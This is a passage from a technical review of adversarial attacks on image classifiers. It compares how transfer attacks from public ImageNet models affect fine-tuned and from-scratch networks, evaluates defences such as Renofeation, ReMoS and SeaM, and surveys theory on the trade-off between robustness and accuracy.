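An adversarially trained surrogate lowers the accuracy of ordinary targets by a further 6 points. Awad and colleagues think that adversarial training makes networks rely on recognisable parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, which other networks also use, so a perturbation that disrupts those parts should work on many networks. They support this with maps of the pixels that influence each network's answer, but these maps don't prove that the shared parts cause the transfer.

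Awad and colleagues attacked only ImageNet classifiers in the experiment, so their result doesn't show how much an adversarially trained surrogate would help against a network trained from scratch on a small dataset.

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) found the opposite for undefended targets, which were more vulnerable to attacks from undefended surrogates than from defended ones. They ran nine transferred attacks against 12 undefended CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255. Undefended surrogates raised the average error rate from 5.98% to 77.41%, while three defended surrogates from RobustBench raised it only to between 20.70% and 28.21%. Undefended surrogates were also much more effective against undefended targets on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255.

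The strength of the adversarial training probably explains most of the disagreement. RobustBench ranks its CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, so the defended surrogates had presumably trained against fairly large perturbations, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues also saw transfer get worse in that range. This explanation fits one of the nine attacks, which keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate before computing perturbations. The most robust surrogate raised the error rate to 95.48% with this attack. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training undoes the surrogate's robustness.

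*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that attacks transfer better from robust networks to non-robust ones than in the other direction. Because robust targets are harder to attack anyway, this doesn't show which surrogate an attacker should use against an ordinary from-scratch network. Mild adversarial training of the surrogate seems to help the attack a little, and strong adversarial training seems to hurt it. However, Fenaux and colleagues don't state their targets' starting weights, and the evidence for from-scratch targets comes only from CIFAR-10.

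### Perturbations made from unrelated photographs

In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) gave the attacker the target model's weights but none of its medical images. They trained Inception V3 from scratch on 7,000 skin lesion photographs, 7,840 cross-section scans of the retina and 1,800 chest X-rays. It was about as accurate as the fine-tuned version on the scans and X-rays, but less accurate on the skin lesions, at 79.2% compared with 87.7% for the fine-tuned version.

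For each network, they built a universal perturbation, a single pattern to add to every image. The algorithm starts with a blank pattern. For each of 100,000 ImageNet photographs in turn, it computes an FGSM step on the target network, adds it to the pattern, and keeps the pattern's overall size within a limit.

The table gives the fooling rate, the share of medical images whose predicted label changes when the pattern is added. This rate includes images the network had already misclassified, so it isn't quite the same as the attack success rate.

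| Source of the pattern | Skin lesions | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own training images | 92.7% | 74.5% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 50.0% | 75.3% | 22.2% |
| Random noise of the same size | 7.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% |

In the middle row, the attacker computed every step with the medical network's own gradients but had no access to the training data. This is a white-box attack, not one transferred from ImageNet, so it doesn't contradict the low success rates of attacks through the public ImageNet model.

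Keeping medical images secret won't protect a network if its weights leak. The from-scratch networks had never trained on photographs of dogs or cars, yet their responses to such photographs revealed patterns that also changed their diagnoses. On the retinal scans, ImageNet photographs worked as well for finding these patterns as the network's own training images.

Training from scratch still made this attack harder on two of the three datasets. Patterns half as large fooled the fine-tuned networks on about 80% of skin lesions and 50% of X-rays. They also fooled the fine-tuned networks on 40–60% of retinal scans, but the difference in pattern size makes it impossible to tell which network was more robust there.

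### White-box attacks with a larger budget

An attacker who has the weights usually has no reason to limit the attack to one pattern for all images. With a separate perturbation for each image, Zhang and colleagues found a white-box advantage for from-scratch networks on all seven of their datasets under PGD-10, but that was with a budget of 0.5. They also ran the attack with a budget of 2.0, almost certainly two levels out of 255. The figures are robust accuracy:

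| Dataset | From scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 5.45% | 0.00% |
| NICO | 3.89% | 0.08% |
| Flowers | 39.31% | 0.24% |
| Cars | 6.90% | 0.00% |
| Food | 0.61% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.14% | 0.00% |
| Alphabet | 95.73% | 0.00% |

At the larger budget, the from-scratch networks classify at most 7% of images correctly on five of the seven datasets, down from between 28% and 57% at the smaller budget. They are still ahead, but a 5-point lead on the pets dataset is of little use when the network misclassifies almost every attacked image.

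A change of two levels out of 255 is a quarter of the usual 8/255 and very hard to see, but unlike a half-level change, it survives saving to an ordinary image file. The large white-box advantage on photographs appears mainly at the half-level budget, which an attacker who has to submit such a file could therefore hardly use.

The 39.31% that makes the flowers look like an exception is probably far too high, because AutoAttack pushed the same network's accuracy much lower with a nominally smaller budget.

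The letters are the only dataset on which a from-scratch network clearly withstands the larger budget. Each letter has plenty of training images and a simple outline, and changing each pixel by two levels is far too little to turn an A into a B. Photographs of similar bird species have no such outline, and a network trained on 30 pictures of each species has much less chance of learning which details are reliable. A developer who expects white-box attacks on that kind of dataset needs a defence such as adversarial training, whatever the starting weights.

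## Training from random weights while imitating the pre-trained network

A network trained from random weights resists attacks built on the public ImageNet model, but it lacks much of the accuracy that pre-training brings. Chin and colleagues proposed Renofeation to combine this robustness with the accuracy of pre-training. The developer trains a new network from random weights while making it imitate the pre-trained network's activations on the target images. They tested the method against an attacker who has only the public model, not against a white-box attacker.

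### How Renofeation works

The method needs two networks of the same architecture. The *teacher* is the public ImageNet model, whose weights $\theta^0$ stay fixed. The *student* starts from random weights $\theta$. For each batch of target images, the developer runs both networks and adjusts the student's weights to lower

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\sum_{l}\lVert f_l(x,\theta)-f_l(x,\theta^{0})\rVert_2^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

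The first term is the ordinary classification loss, from which the student learns the new labels. The middle term is the DELTA penalty, used here to pull a randomly initialized student towards the teacher rather than to hold pre-trained features in place. The last term is weight decay.

Imitating the pre-trained teacher gives the student much more to learn from in each photograph than the label alone. The label on an action photograph only identifies one of 40 classes. The last block of a ResNet-18 outputs 25,088 numbers for the same photograph, based on features that the teacher learned from more than a million other photographs.

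Renofeation then adds two techniques that keep the student from becoming too exact a copy. *Spatial dropout* acts during training. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of maps, one per channel, and each map shows where in the image some pattern occurs. Ordinary dropout sets single values to zero at random, but neighbouring values in a map are so alike that the network can easily fill the gaps. Spatial dropout removes whole maps instead. With probability $p$ it sets channel $c$ of a layer to zero, and it scales up the channels that remain:

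$$\tilde f_{l,c}=\frac{m_c}{1-p}\,f_{l,c},\qquad m_c=\begin{cases}0&\text{with probability }p\\ 1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The student therefore has to recognise an action even when, say, the map that responds to hands is missing. After training, all the maps stay on.

*Stochastic weight averaging* comes late in training. Each small batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, so they wander around a region of low loss without settling. The developer saves the weights at $K$ points along the way and uses their mean:

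$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k$$

The mean tends to lie nearer the middle of the region, where small changes to the weights matter less, and it often works better on new images. The result is a single network that runs as fast as any other of its size.

### What the noise contributes

Chin and colleagues measured the effect of these additions on Stanford 40 Actions, with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 0.4. The last column is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that remain correct under the attack.

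| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy if every image is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no teacher | 51.90% | 5.82% | 49% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 77.19% | 73.75% | 20% |
| Random start, imitating the teacher | 76.79% | 60.83% | 30% |
| The same, with dropout and averaging | 79.07% | 7.16% | 73% |

Imitation alone recovers almost all of the lost accuracy, but it also brings back most of the vulnerability, even though the student never had any of the teacher's weights. A random start evidently doesn't protect a network by itself. Ordinary from-scratch networks resist the attack because they learn features that differ from the public model's, whereas a student that imitates the public model learns similar ones. This agrees with the earlier comparison of L2-SP and DELTA, where similar activations did more harm than similar weights.

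Plain imitation seems to reproduce the teacher's responses to perturbations as well as its activation values, probably because some of those values depend on non-robust features. The penalty does not require this, since it compares activations only on the training photographs, whereas the attack exploits how they change when the pixels change. A student could in principle match the teacher on all 4,000 photographs and still respond differently to a perturbation.

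With dropout and averaging, the attack success rate falls to 7.16%, close to that of a network trained without a teacher. Clean accuracy also rises, slightly exceeding DELTA's 77.69%. On this dataset there is no trade-off, because Renofeation labels more images correctly than fine-tuning with or without an attack.

Why the noise helps so much is less clear. One effect of dropout can be worked out exactly. If it acts on a channel just before the comparison with the teacher, the expected penalty for that channel is

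$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde f_{l,c}-f^{0}_{l,c}\rVert_2^2=\lVert f_{l,c}-f^{0}_{l,c}\rVert_2^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\lVert f_{l,c}\rVert_2^2$$

where $f^0_{l,c}$ is the teacher's activation. The extra term penalises large activations, and the student minimises the sum by copying the teacher at $1-p$ times its strength. At $p=0.1$, for example, every activation would be 10% weaker. That would hardly trouble an attacker, since the perturbation would still drive the same units.

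A better explanation may be that a student trained with missing channels learns not to depend on any single channel. Even if the student has a unit like the one the attack targets, its decision may depend on so many others that disturbing that unit rarely changes the label. But if this is why Renofeation works, the defence could be weaker against an attack that disturbs all the features at once, such as the backbone attack of Arakelyan and colleagues.

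### Why the dogs are an exception

On Stanford Dogs, Renofeation reaches a clean accuracy of 78.11%, compared with 70.77% for training from scratch and 84.39% for DELTA. It closes only a little over half of the gap between training from scratch and DELTA.

All the pictures in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet, so the teacher's weights were already suited to the task. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training pictures per class, or about 150,000 for these 120 breeds, while Stanford Dogs has 12,000. A fine-tuned network keeps what the weights learned from the larger collection, but a Renofeation student is trained only on the teacher's responses to the smaller one. The overlap between ImageNet and the test photographs may also account for some of the gap.

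The loss of clean accuracy may still be worth accepting, because the fine-tuned dog network is very easy to attack through the public model. Even on the pessimistic assumption that the same attack made the Renofeation network misclassify a fifth of the images it otherwise gets right, Renofeation would be a better choice than plain fine-tuning once about 6% of images were attacked. Ordinary training from scratch becomes better only at 16%.

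### Training cost and a shorter rerun

Before averaging begins, Chin and colleagues train for three times as many iterations as fine-tuning takes. Each iteration also passes the images through the teacher. A normal training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so this extra pass adds about a third. Altogether, Renofeation needs around four times the computation of plain fine-tuning. This is manageable with a few thousand images, and the developer can discard the teacher afterwards. But the method needs a suitable teacher, and someone would have to train one first for a new architecture or for images with an unusual number of colour bands.

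Renofeation performed much worse when another group reran it. In the study that introduced ReMoS, Zhang and colleagues compared seven training methods on the same five datasets and found Renofeation less accurate than fine-tuning. It was also less accurate with a ResNet-50 than with a ResNet-18, which they attribute to a more complex network being harder to train on so few images.

However, they gave every method 30,000 iterations, a shorter schedule than Renofeation was designed for. This seems to matter a lot. Averaged over both architectures, their from-scratch baseline reached only 58% of the accuracy of fine-tuning, while the ResNet-18 networks that Chin and colleagues trained from scratch for much longer reached 83% of the accuracy of plain fine-tuning on the same datasets. The rerun is therefore poor evidence that Renofeation fails, but it does show that a developer who can't train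 for long shouldn't expect the published accuracy.

### An attacker who knows about the defence

Chin and colleagues varied the architecture and the number of training images, but they always used the same attack, which targeted one unit. An attacker who knew that a developer used Renofeation would have better options, such as training a second Renofeation student and computing the perturbations on it. This is possible because the recipe and the teacher are public, as are the training photographs for a dataset such as the birds.

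Such a surrogate would have the same architecture and teacher as the target, and perhaps the same images, differing only in the random choices made during training. Attacks transfer between ordinary from-scratch networks at high rates on CIFAR-10, and two students of one teacher presumably have more in common than two networks trained on labels alone. The 7.16% is therefore weak evidence of how often this attacker would succeed.

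*Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a different defence, which protects a fine-tuned classifier with a set of small checkers. Each checker is a heavily pruned network that distinguishes just two classes. When the classifier labels a face as person A, the system picks five checkers at random from those that distinguish A from another person, and rejects the image if any of them gives a different label. Pruning makes the checkers differ from the public model, so a perturbation computed on that model seldom fools all of them.

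On a face recognition task with 83 people, this defence lowered the success rate of attacks aiming for any wrong label from 99.8% to 8.5%. The attacker had only the public model and didn't know about the checkers. When Wu and colleagues told the attacker how the defence works but not how heavily each checker was pruned, the rate rose to 40.0%. When the attacker had exact copies of the checkers, it rose to 80.1%. They conclude that the system stays robust even when the attacker knows the strategy, which is hard to reconcile with the 80.1% success rate.

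The checkers also have practical drawbacks. Covering every pair among 83 people takes 3,403 checkers, although they share most of their weights and add only about 3% to the memory needed. Classifying one image takes about 2.1 seconds on a single processor core instead of 0.5, and a rejected image gets no label. A slower variant, in which all the checkers vote on the label, classified about 91% of the attacked faces correctly.

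### Pushing the activations away from the teacher's

Another defence does nearly the opposite of Renofeation. It starts from a network built on the teacher's weights and retrains it to move its activations away from the teacher's. The attack it was meant to stop, described in *Risks of Transferring Knowledge from Deep* (2018), needs neither the private network's weights nor repeated queries. The attacker alters a photograph of person A until the public teacher's activations at some layer resemble those for a photograph of person B. A private network that reuses the teacher's layers up to that layer will then tend to classify the altered photograph as person B.

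The defence retrains every layer to minimise the classification loss, subject to a minimum distance from the teacher at the chosen layer $K$:

$$\sum_{x}\big\lVert\,w\circ\big(f_K(x,\theta^0)-f_K(x,\theta)\big)\big\rVert_2>D$$

The sum is over the training images. Each entry of $w$ is the total size of one unit's outgoing weights, and $\circ$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, so differences count more in units that strongly affect the next layer. The developer can raise the threshold $D$ until clean accuracy drops too far.

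Wu and colleagues tested this defence alongside their checkers, on faces and on 43 kinds of traffic sign. The attacker had the public model and could change the structure of the picture only up to a limit, chosen to make the perturbation hard to notice. A "chosen label" attack succeeds only if the network outputs the label the attacker wants.

| Defence | Faces, clean accuracy | Faces, chosen label | Faces, any wrong label | Signs, clean accuracy | Signs, chosen label | Signs, any wrong label |
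|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 92.5% | 99.8% | 96.5% | 43.5% | 95.2% |
| Activations pushed away | 95.1% | 20.6% | 79.0% | 94.0% | 8.4% | 62.7% |
| Pruned checkers | 91.6% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 92.9% | 5.6% | 8.1% |

Pushing the activations away lowers accuracy by about 3 points and makes it much harder to impersonate a particular person. It does little to stop an attacker who only wants to cause a mistake of any kind. The perturbation still disrupts the features, but it no longer shifts them toward the attacker's target.

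A network can satisfy the distance constraint without changing how it reacts to an attack. If every activation at layer $K$ were twice the teacher's and the next layer's weights were half as large, the distance would be large but every decision would stay the same. Distance on clean images is therefore only a rough guide to robustness. Renofeation trains the network to reduce that distance and still gets a low attack success rate, though the two defences were tested against different attacks on different tasks.

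Wu and colleagues found that the distance method sometimes doesn't suit small datasets, because it retrains the whole network, which is harder with fewer images. They didn't compare the defences with a network trained from scratch on either of their tasks.

### Keeping only the relevant weights

A less drastic option is to keep only the pre-trained weights that the new task needs. An ImageNet model can distinguish a thousand classes, but a bird classifier doesn't need the weights used only to recognize vehicles. Fine-tuning on bird photographs leaves those weights nearly unchanged, so a perturbation that exploits them may still fool the bird classifier. ReMoS, a method by Zhang and colleagues, is meant to find and reset such weights before fine-tuning.

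The developer passes the target images through the public model and counts, for each unit, how many images push its activation above a threshold. A weight's coverage is the sum of the counts for the two units it connects. ReMoS then ranks all the weights twice, once by coverage and once by absolute size, and computes

$$\text{score}=\text{rank by coverage}-\text{rank by size}$$

The highest ranks go to the largest values. Weights with low scores become zero, and the developer fine-tunes the network as usual.

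Zhang and colleagues prefer small weights because they reason that large weights carry most of what the teacher learned, including its flaws, so the student should inherit as few large weights as the task allows. One of their baselines supports this, since removing the smallest 80% of the weights left the inherited vulnerability almost unchanged, at 1.06 times the level of plain fine-tuning. The large weights that ReMoS removes lie mostly in the deeper layers, which detect the more specialised features.

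Zhang and colleagues measure an inheritance rate, the share of adversarial images made on the public model that also fool the private network. Under the single-unit attack, ReMoS reduced this rate to 0.25 times that of fine-tuning for ResNet-18 and 0.22 times for ResNet-50, while accuracy fell by less than 2%. In many cases the rate was comparable to that of a network trained from scratch. ReMoS did less well against perturbations chosen according to which units they activate, with a rate 0.37 times that of fine-tuning. Its advantage over Renofeation is speed, since computing the scores takes minutes and training is about as fast as fine-tuning.

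The drawback of ReMoS is that unit counts are an indirect measure of what a task needs. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, search for the relevant weights directly. Their tool, SeaM, gives every weight $i$ a switch $M_i$ that is either 1 (keep) or 0 (remove). It leaves the $N$ pre-trained weights as they are, adds a new output layer, and looks for the switches that minimise

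$$L_{\text{class}}+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}M_i$$

The first part is the classification loss on the target images. The second is the share of weights kept, so a weight is kept only if removing it would reduce accuracy enough.

Gradient descent makes small changes, so it can't adjust a switch that is only on or off. SeaM therefore keeps a continuous score for each switch and turns the switch on when the score is above zero. It updates the scores by computing the gradient as if this threshold weren't there. After the search converges, the developer fine-tunes the remaining weights.

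Qi and colleagues compared SeaM with fine-tuning and ReMoS on the same five datasets, again with perturbations made on the public model. The figures are averages across datasets. For comparison, the last row gives results for the ResNet-18 networks that Chin and colleagues trained from scratch and attacked using their own settings.

| Method | ResNet-18, clean accuracy | ResNet-18, inheritance rate | ResNet-50, clean accuracy | ResNet-50, inheritance rate |
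|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 80% | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| ReMoS | 74% | 40% | 82% | 19% |
| SeaM | 79% | 19% | 84% | 14% |
| From scratch | 68% | 3–7% | – | – |

According to the abstract, SeaM inherits 57% fewer defects than fine-tuning. The difference is 57 percentage points, from 73% with fine-tuning to 16% with SeaM over both architectures, which is a relative reduction of 78%.

An inheritance rate seems to be close to an attack success rate. The ResNet-18 networks from SeaM misclassify 21% of clean images but only 19% of attacked ones, which makes sense only if the second figure excludes most of the images they already got wrong. On that reading, the SeaM network would classify about 64% of images correctly if all of them were attacked, roughly the same as the from-scratch networks, and would be 11 points more accurate than them on clean images. It is one point less accurate than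 a fine-tuned network on clean images, but more accurate overall once about 2% of images are attacked. These estimates are approximate because they multiply averages and combine two groups' settings, but the advantage over ordinary training from scratch is large.

SeaM removes about half the weights from each network, whereas ReMoS removes only 10% from ResNet-18 and 3% from ResNet-50. Qi and colleagues attribute the lower inheritance with SeaM to this difference.

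ReMoS also did worse in this comparison than in its own paper. With ResNet-18, it lost 6 points of accuracy instead of less than 2%, and its inheritance rate was 40% instead of 15%. Qi and colleagues attribute the higher inheritance rate to their leaving out dropout, which ReMoS used during fine-tuning. When they added dropout to all three methods, the inheritance rate for ResNet-18 fell from 79% to 44% for fine-tuning, from 40% to 20% for ReMoS and from 19% to 12% for SeaM.

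Dropout nearly halves the vulnerability of a network that keeps all its pre-trained weights, so it could account for much of Renofeation's protection. The random start still helps, since 44% is far above 7.16%. A developer who plans to fine-tune anyway can add dropout with almost no downside, at least if this attacker is the only concern.

None of these studies compared SeaM with Renofeation directly. SeaM has the advantage of working with existing weights, and it produces a smaller network. In a different set of tasks, which involved distinguishing related ImageNet classes such as those within one group of animals or objects, it kept only about a tenth of a ResNet-50's weights. The resulting networks averaged 85.63% accuracy, against 75.56% for networks trained from scratch. However, the original model had already learned to recognise those classes from ImageNet, so the comparison favours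 SeaM in the same way that Stanford Dogs favours fine-tuning. *NeMo* (2025) continues this line of work by training a network from the outset to divide into reusable modules.

### Attacks that carry over without shared weights

Related defences use imitation against other threats. *AdaptGuard* (2023) deals with a model whose provider may have planted a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a wrong answer. The developer trains a new network on that model's predictions instead of starting from its weights. Predictions contain less information than activations at every layer, so they probably pass on less of both the useful features and the harmful ones.

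More recent research has done at least as much to extend the attacks. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) studies vision transformers and looks for the layers of a public model where a perturbation does the most damage. The distorted features stayed distorted after fine-tuning. Networks were more vulnerable when the developer had trained only a small number of weights, because their features stayed closer to the original. Li and colleagues found that some methods that train few weights gave a better balance of clean and robust accuracy under white-box attack, so a choice that protects against a white-box attacker can also help an attacker who uses the public model.

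*As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) raises a more basic problem for defences that rely on discarding weights. It tests attacks on systems built on models trained on paired images and text. Perturbations often worked even when the attacker's model and the target's had different architectures, and for some targets, perturbations from a mismatched model did more damage than those from a matching one. The paper says the likely cause is that all these models went through the same kind of pre-training and picked up similar non-robust features. Two networks with different architectures can't share weights layer by layer, so what they have in common must come from what they learned. A Renofeation student also learns from the public model, and only dropout and averaging keep it from learning the same weaknesses.

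## Why adversarial training from scratch lowers clean accuracy

Renofeation and related defences are meant to stop an attacker who has only the public ImageNet model. The main defence against a white-box attacker is adversarial training, which usually lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network from scratch on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training with perturbations of up to 8/255. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under a 20-step white-box PGD attack from almost zero to 45.8%.

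The cost rises with the budget. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained a much narrower network of the same type on CIFAR-10. They attacked it with white-box PGD at the same budget they had used in training:

| Budget | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
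| 2/255 | 92.20% | 0.99% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 92.20% | 0.08% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 92.20% | 0.00% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Mixing in unaltered images still leaves a tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, training on half clean and half attacked images raised clean accuracy by 5 points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.

Researchers disagree about why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The drop could come from the images themselves, from having too few of them, or from flaws in the networks and training methods. The cause matters for small datasets because a shortage of images would affect them most.

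### What the network stops using

A linear classifier shows exactly what adversarial training changes. Suppose it chooses between the labels $+1$ and $-1$ by the sign of its weighted sum of pixel values. An attacker who can move every pixel by $\varepsilon$ can lower the score for the correct label $y$ from $y\,w^\top x$ to

$$y\,w^\top x-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Each unit of weight on a pixel therefore costs $\varepsilon$, and it earns the pixel's average agreement with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y x_i]$. Roughly speaking, a pixel is worth using only if its agreement is greater than $\varepsilon$. Ordinary training has no such threshold, so any agreement at all is worth some weight.

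Tsipras and colleagues found this threshold in a classifier adversarially trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, with a perturbation budget of 0.2 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale. The ordinary classifier had nonzero weights even on pixels that barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training reduced those weights to zero and lowered the total absolute weight from 41.08 to 13.69.

Deep networks have no such simple formula, but adversarial training seems to change them in a similar way. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels looks like noise in an ordinary network, but follows edges and other visible parts of the object in an adversarially trained one. If the allowed perturbation is large enough, an attack on an adversarially trained network adds recognisable parts of another class to the image.

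### Features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the discarded patterns carry real information, so a robust classifier has to be less accurate. Their toy distribution adds one reliable feature to the many weak ones described earlier. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and

$$x_1=\begin{cases}y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1)$$

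An attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ can shift every weak feature until it points to the wrong label, but can't change the sign of $x_1$ because that would take a budget of at least 1.

Suppose a classifier has error rate $A$ on unaltered examples where $x_1$ is right and error rate $B$ on those where $x_1$ is wrong. Its clean error is $pA+(1-p)B$. Now take an example where $x_1$ is right and let the attacker reverse the weak features. The result looks exactly like an unaltered example of the opposite class with a wrong $x_1$. A classifier that handles those well will give the attacked example the wrong label, so it gets the attacked example right only at rate $B$. By the same reasoning for the remaining examples,

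$$\text{robust accuracy}=pB+(1-p)A\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{clean error}$$

To be robust against this attacker, a classifier must make mistakes on clean data. When $p=0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with $\eta=0.03$ and the attacker has a budget of 0.06. The average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01.

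| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Uses only $x_1$ | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier on this distribution puts all the weight on $x_1$. This lowers clean accuracy by almost 5 percentage points. More data wouldn't help, because the bound holds for every classifier regardless of the amount of training data.

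The result depends on requiring the right answer under the worst perturbation. A random perturbation of the same size changes the average of the weak features by less than 0.002 and almost never changes the decision. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) therefore proposes a weaker goal, which lets a classifier fail on a small share of the allowed perturbations. This eases the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, but a white-box attacker will look for the perturbations on which the classifier is allowed to fail.

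The toy distribution is an example in which the trade-off is unavoidable, but the CIFAR-10 figures don't show whether photographs are like it. We would expect clean accuracy to fall gradually as the perturbation budget grows if photographs contain features of many different strengths, but we would also expect this if the cause were too little training data.

### Why robust learning takes more examples

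In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study a distribution on which one classifier can be both accurate and robust, and ask how many examples it takes to find it. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers,

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\sigma^2 I)$$

so the two classes are round clouds centred on $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. The length of $\theta^*$ is $\sqrt d$, which makes its entries about 1 in size, and the noise $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. A single labelled example is then enough for 99% clean accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy, a number of examples proportional to

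$$\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

is enough, once the budget is above a small threshold. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, again up to a constant, no learning algorithm does meaningfully better than guessing under attack when the noise is at the top of that range.

An example with made-up numbers illustrates why the extra training examples are needed. Each example has 10,000 inputs, every entry of $\theta^*$ is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and the attacker has a budget of 0.25. The classifier multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results to get its weights, and labels a new example by the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs.

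| Training examples | Average score for the correct label | Most the attacker can subtract | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | about 10,200 | over 99.9% | about 47% |
| 25 | 10,000 | about 2,900 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With one training example, each weight is 1 plus noise that is typically several times larger. On a clean example, the noise in 10,000 weights mostly cancels out. But an attacker can push every input in whichever direction does harm, so a weight that is pure noise is as useful to the attacker as a meaningful one. Averaging 25 training examples removes most of the noise, and therefore most of the attacker's ability to change the output.

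By this formula, a classifier needs seven times as many examples for bird photographs as for CIFAR-10 images to reach the same robustness, because each photograph has 49 times as many input values. But CUB-200-2011 has only about 1/170 as many images per class as CIFAR-10. The formula also implies that, in the range where robustness needs extra examples, cutting the perturbation budget to a quarter cuts the number of examples needed to a sixteenth. It shouldn't be used to compute an actual number of photographs, since its constants are unknown and neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

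The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues describe a second distribution, in which every input value is either $-1$ or $+1$. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is again enough. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding such a rounding layer to a digit classifier greatly reduced the number of images it needed. The same layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10. This probably explains why Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier lost only 0.4 points of clean accuracy to adversarial training, and why results on digits are a poor guide to results on photographs.

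Later theory also links robustness to the number of inputs. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), guarantees of robust accuracy on new data must depend on that number unless the data have additional structure.

Schmidt and colleagues' theorem is about robust accuracy, though, and doesn't explain a loss of clean accuracy. In their model, the direction $\theta^*$ is best for both clean and robust accuracy, and a classifier trained on too little data to be robust can still be accurate on clean images.

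### How correct examples can make a classifier worse

Training on too few attacked images can lower clean accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, noted that ordinary and adversarial training both reach 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, yet adversarial training does worse on new ones. They also constructed a problem with a trade-off between robustness and accuracy and showed that extra unlabelled examples could remove the trade-off. The follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), works out the cause in linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class.

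The paper's smallest example has three inputs. Suppose the true weights are $(1,0,1)$ and the only training example is $(0,0,1)$, whose correct answer is 1. Many sets of weights fit this example. Training picks the one with the smallest length, $(0,0,1)$, so the only error is that the first weight is 0 instead of 1.

Now add a second example, $(1,1,0)$, again with its correct answer of 1. The shortest weights that fit both are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$. Half of the missing weight has gone to the first input, where it belongs, and half to the second, where it doesn't. If the first two inputs have mean squares $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in ordinary data and don't correlate with each other, the average squared error on new data is

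$$\lambda_1\ \text{ before}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac14(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)\ \text{ after.}$$

The extra example increases the error whenever $\lambda_2>3\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=10$, the error rises from 1 to 2.75, even though the extra example is correct and some set of weights has zero error.

Adversarial training similarly adds correctly labelled examples, since an attacked photograph of a sparrow still shows a sparrow. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate how such examples can lower accuracy with a curve fitted to points on a staircase. Ordinary training finds a nearly straight line that follows the overall slope. If the curve must also be flat around each training point, as the true staircase is, it fits the staircase near those points but is badly wrong elsewhere.

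In this model, the loss of clean accuracy disappears once the examples are varied enough to determine all the weights. Unlike the explanation by Tsipras and colleagues, this one therefore implies that adversarial training should not lower clean accuracy when there is enough data. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between standard and adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images. This supports their explanation, although the gap may not close completely with more data.

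### Whether the classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tried to settle the question by measuring the images. If two images of different classes differ by less than twice the budget at every pixel, an attacker can turn both into the same picture, and no classifier can get both right. They searched each dataset for the closest pair of images with different labels. Converted to levels out of 255, the distances are:

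| Dataset | Usual budget | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |
| MNIST (digits) | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |

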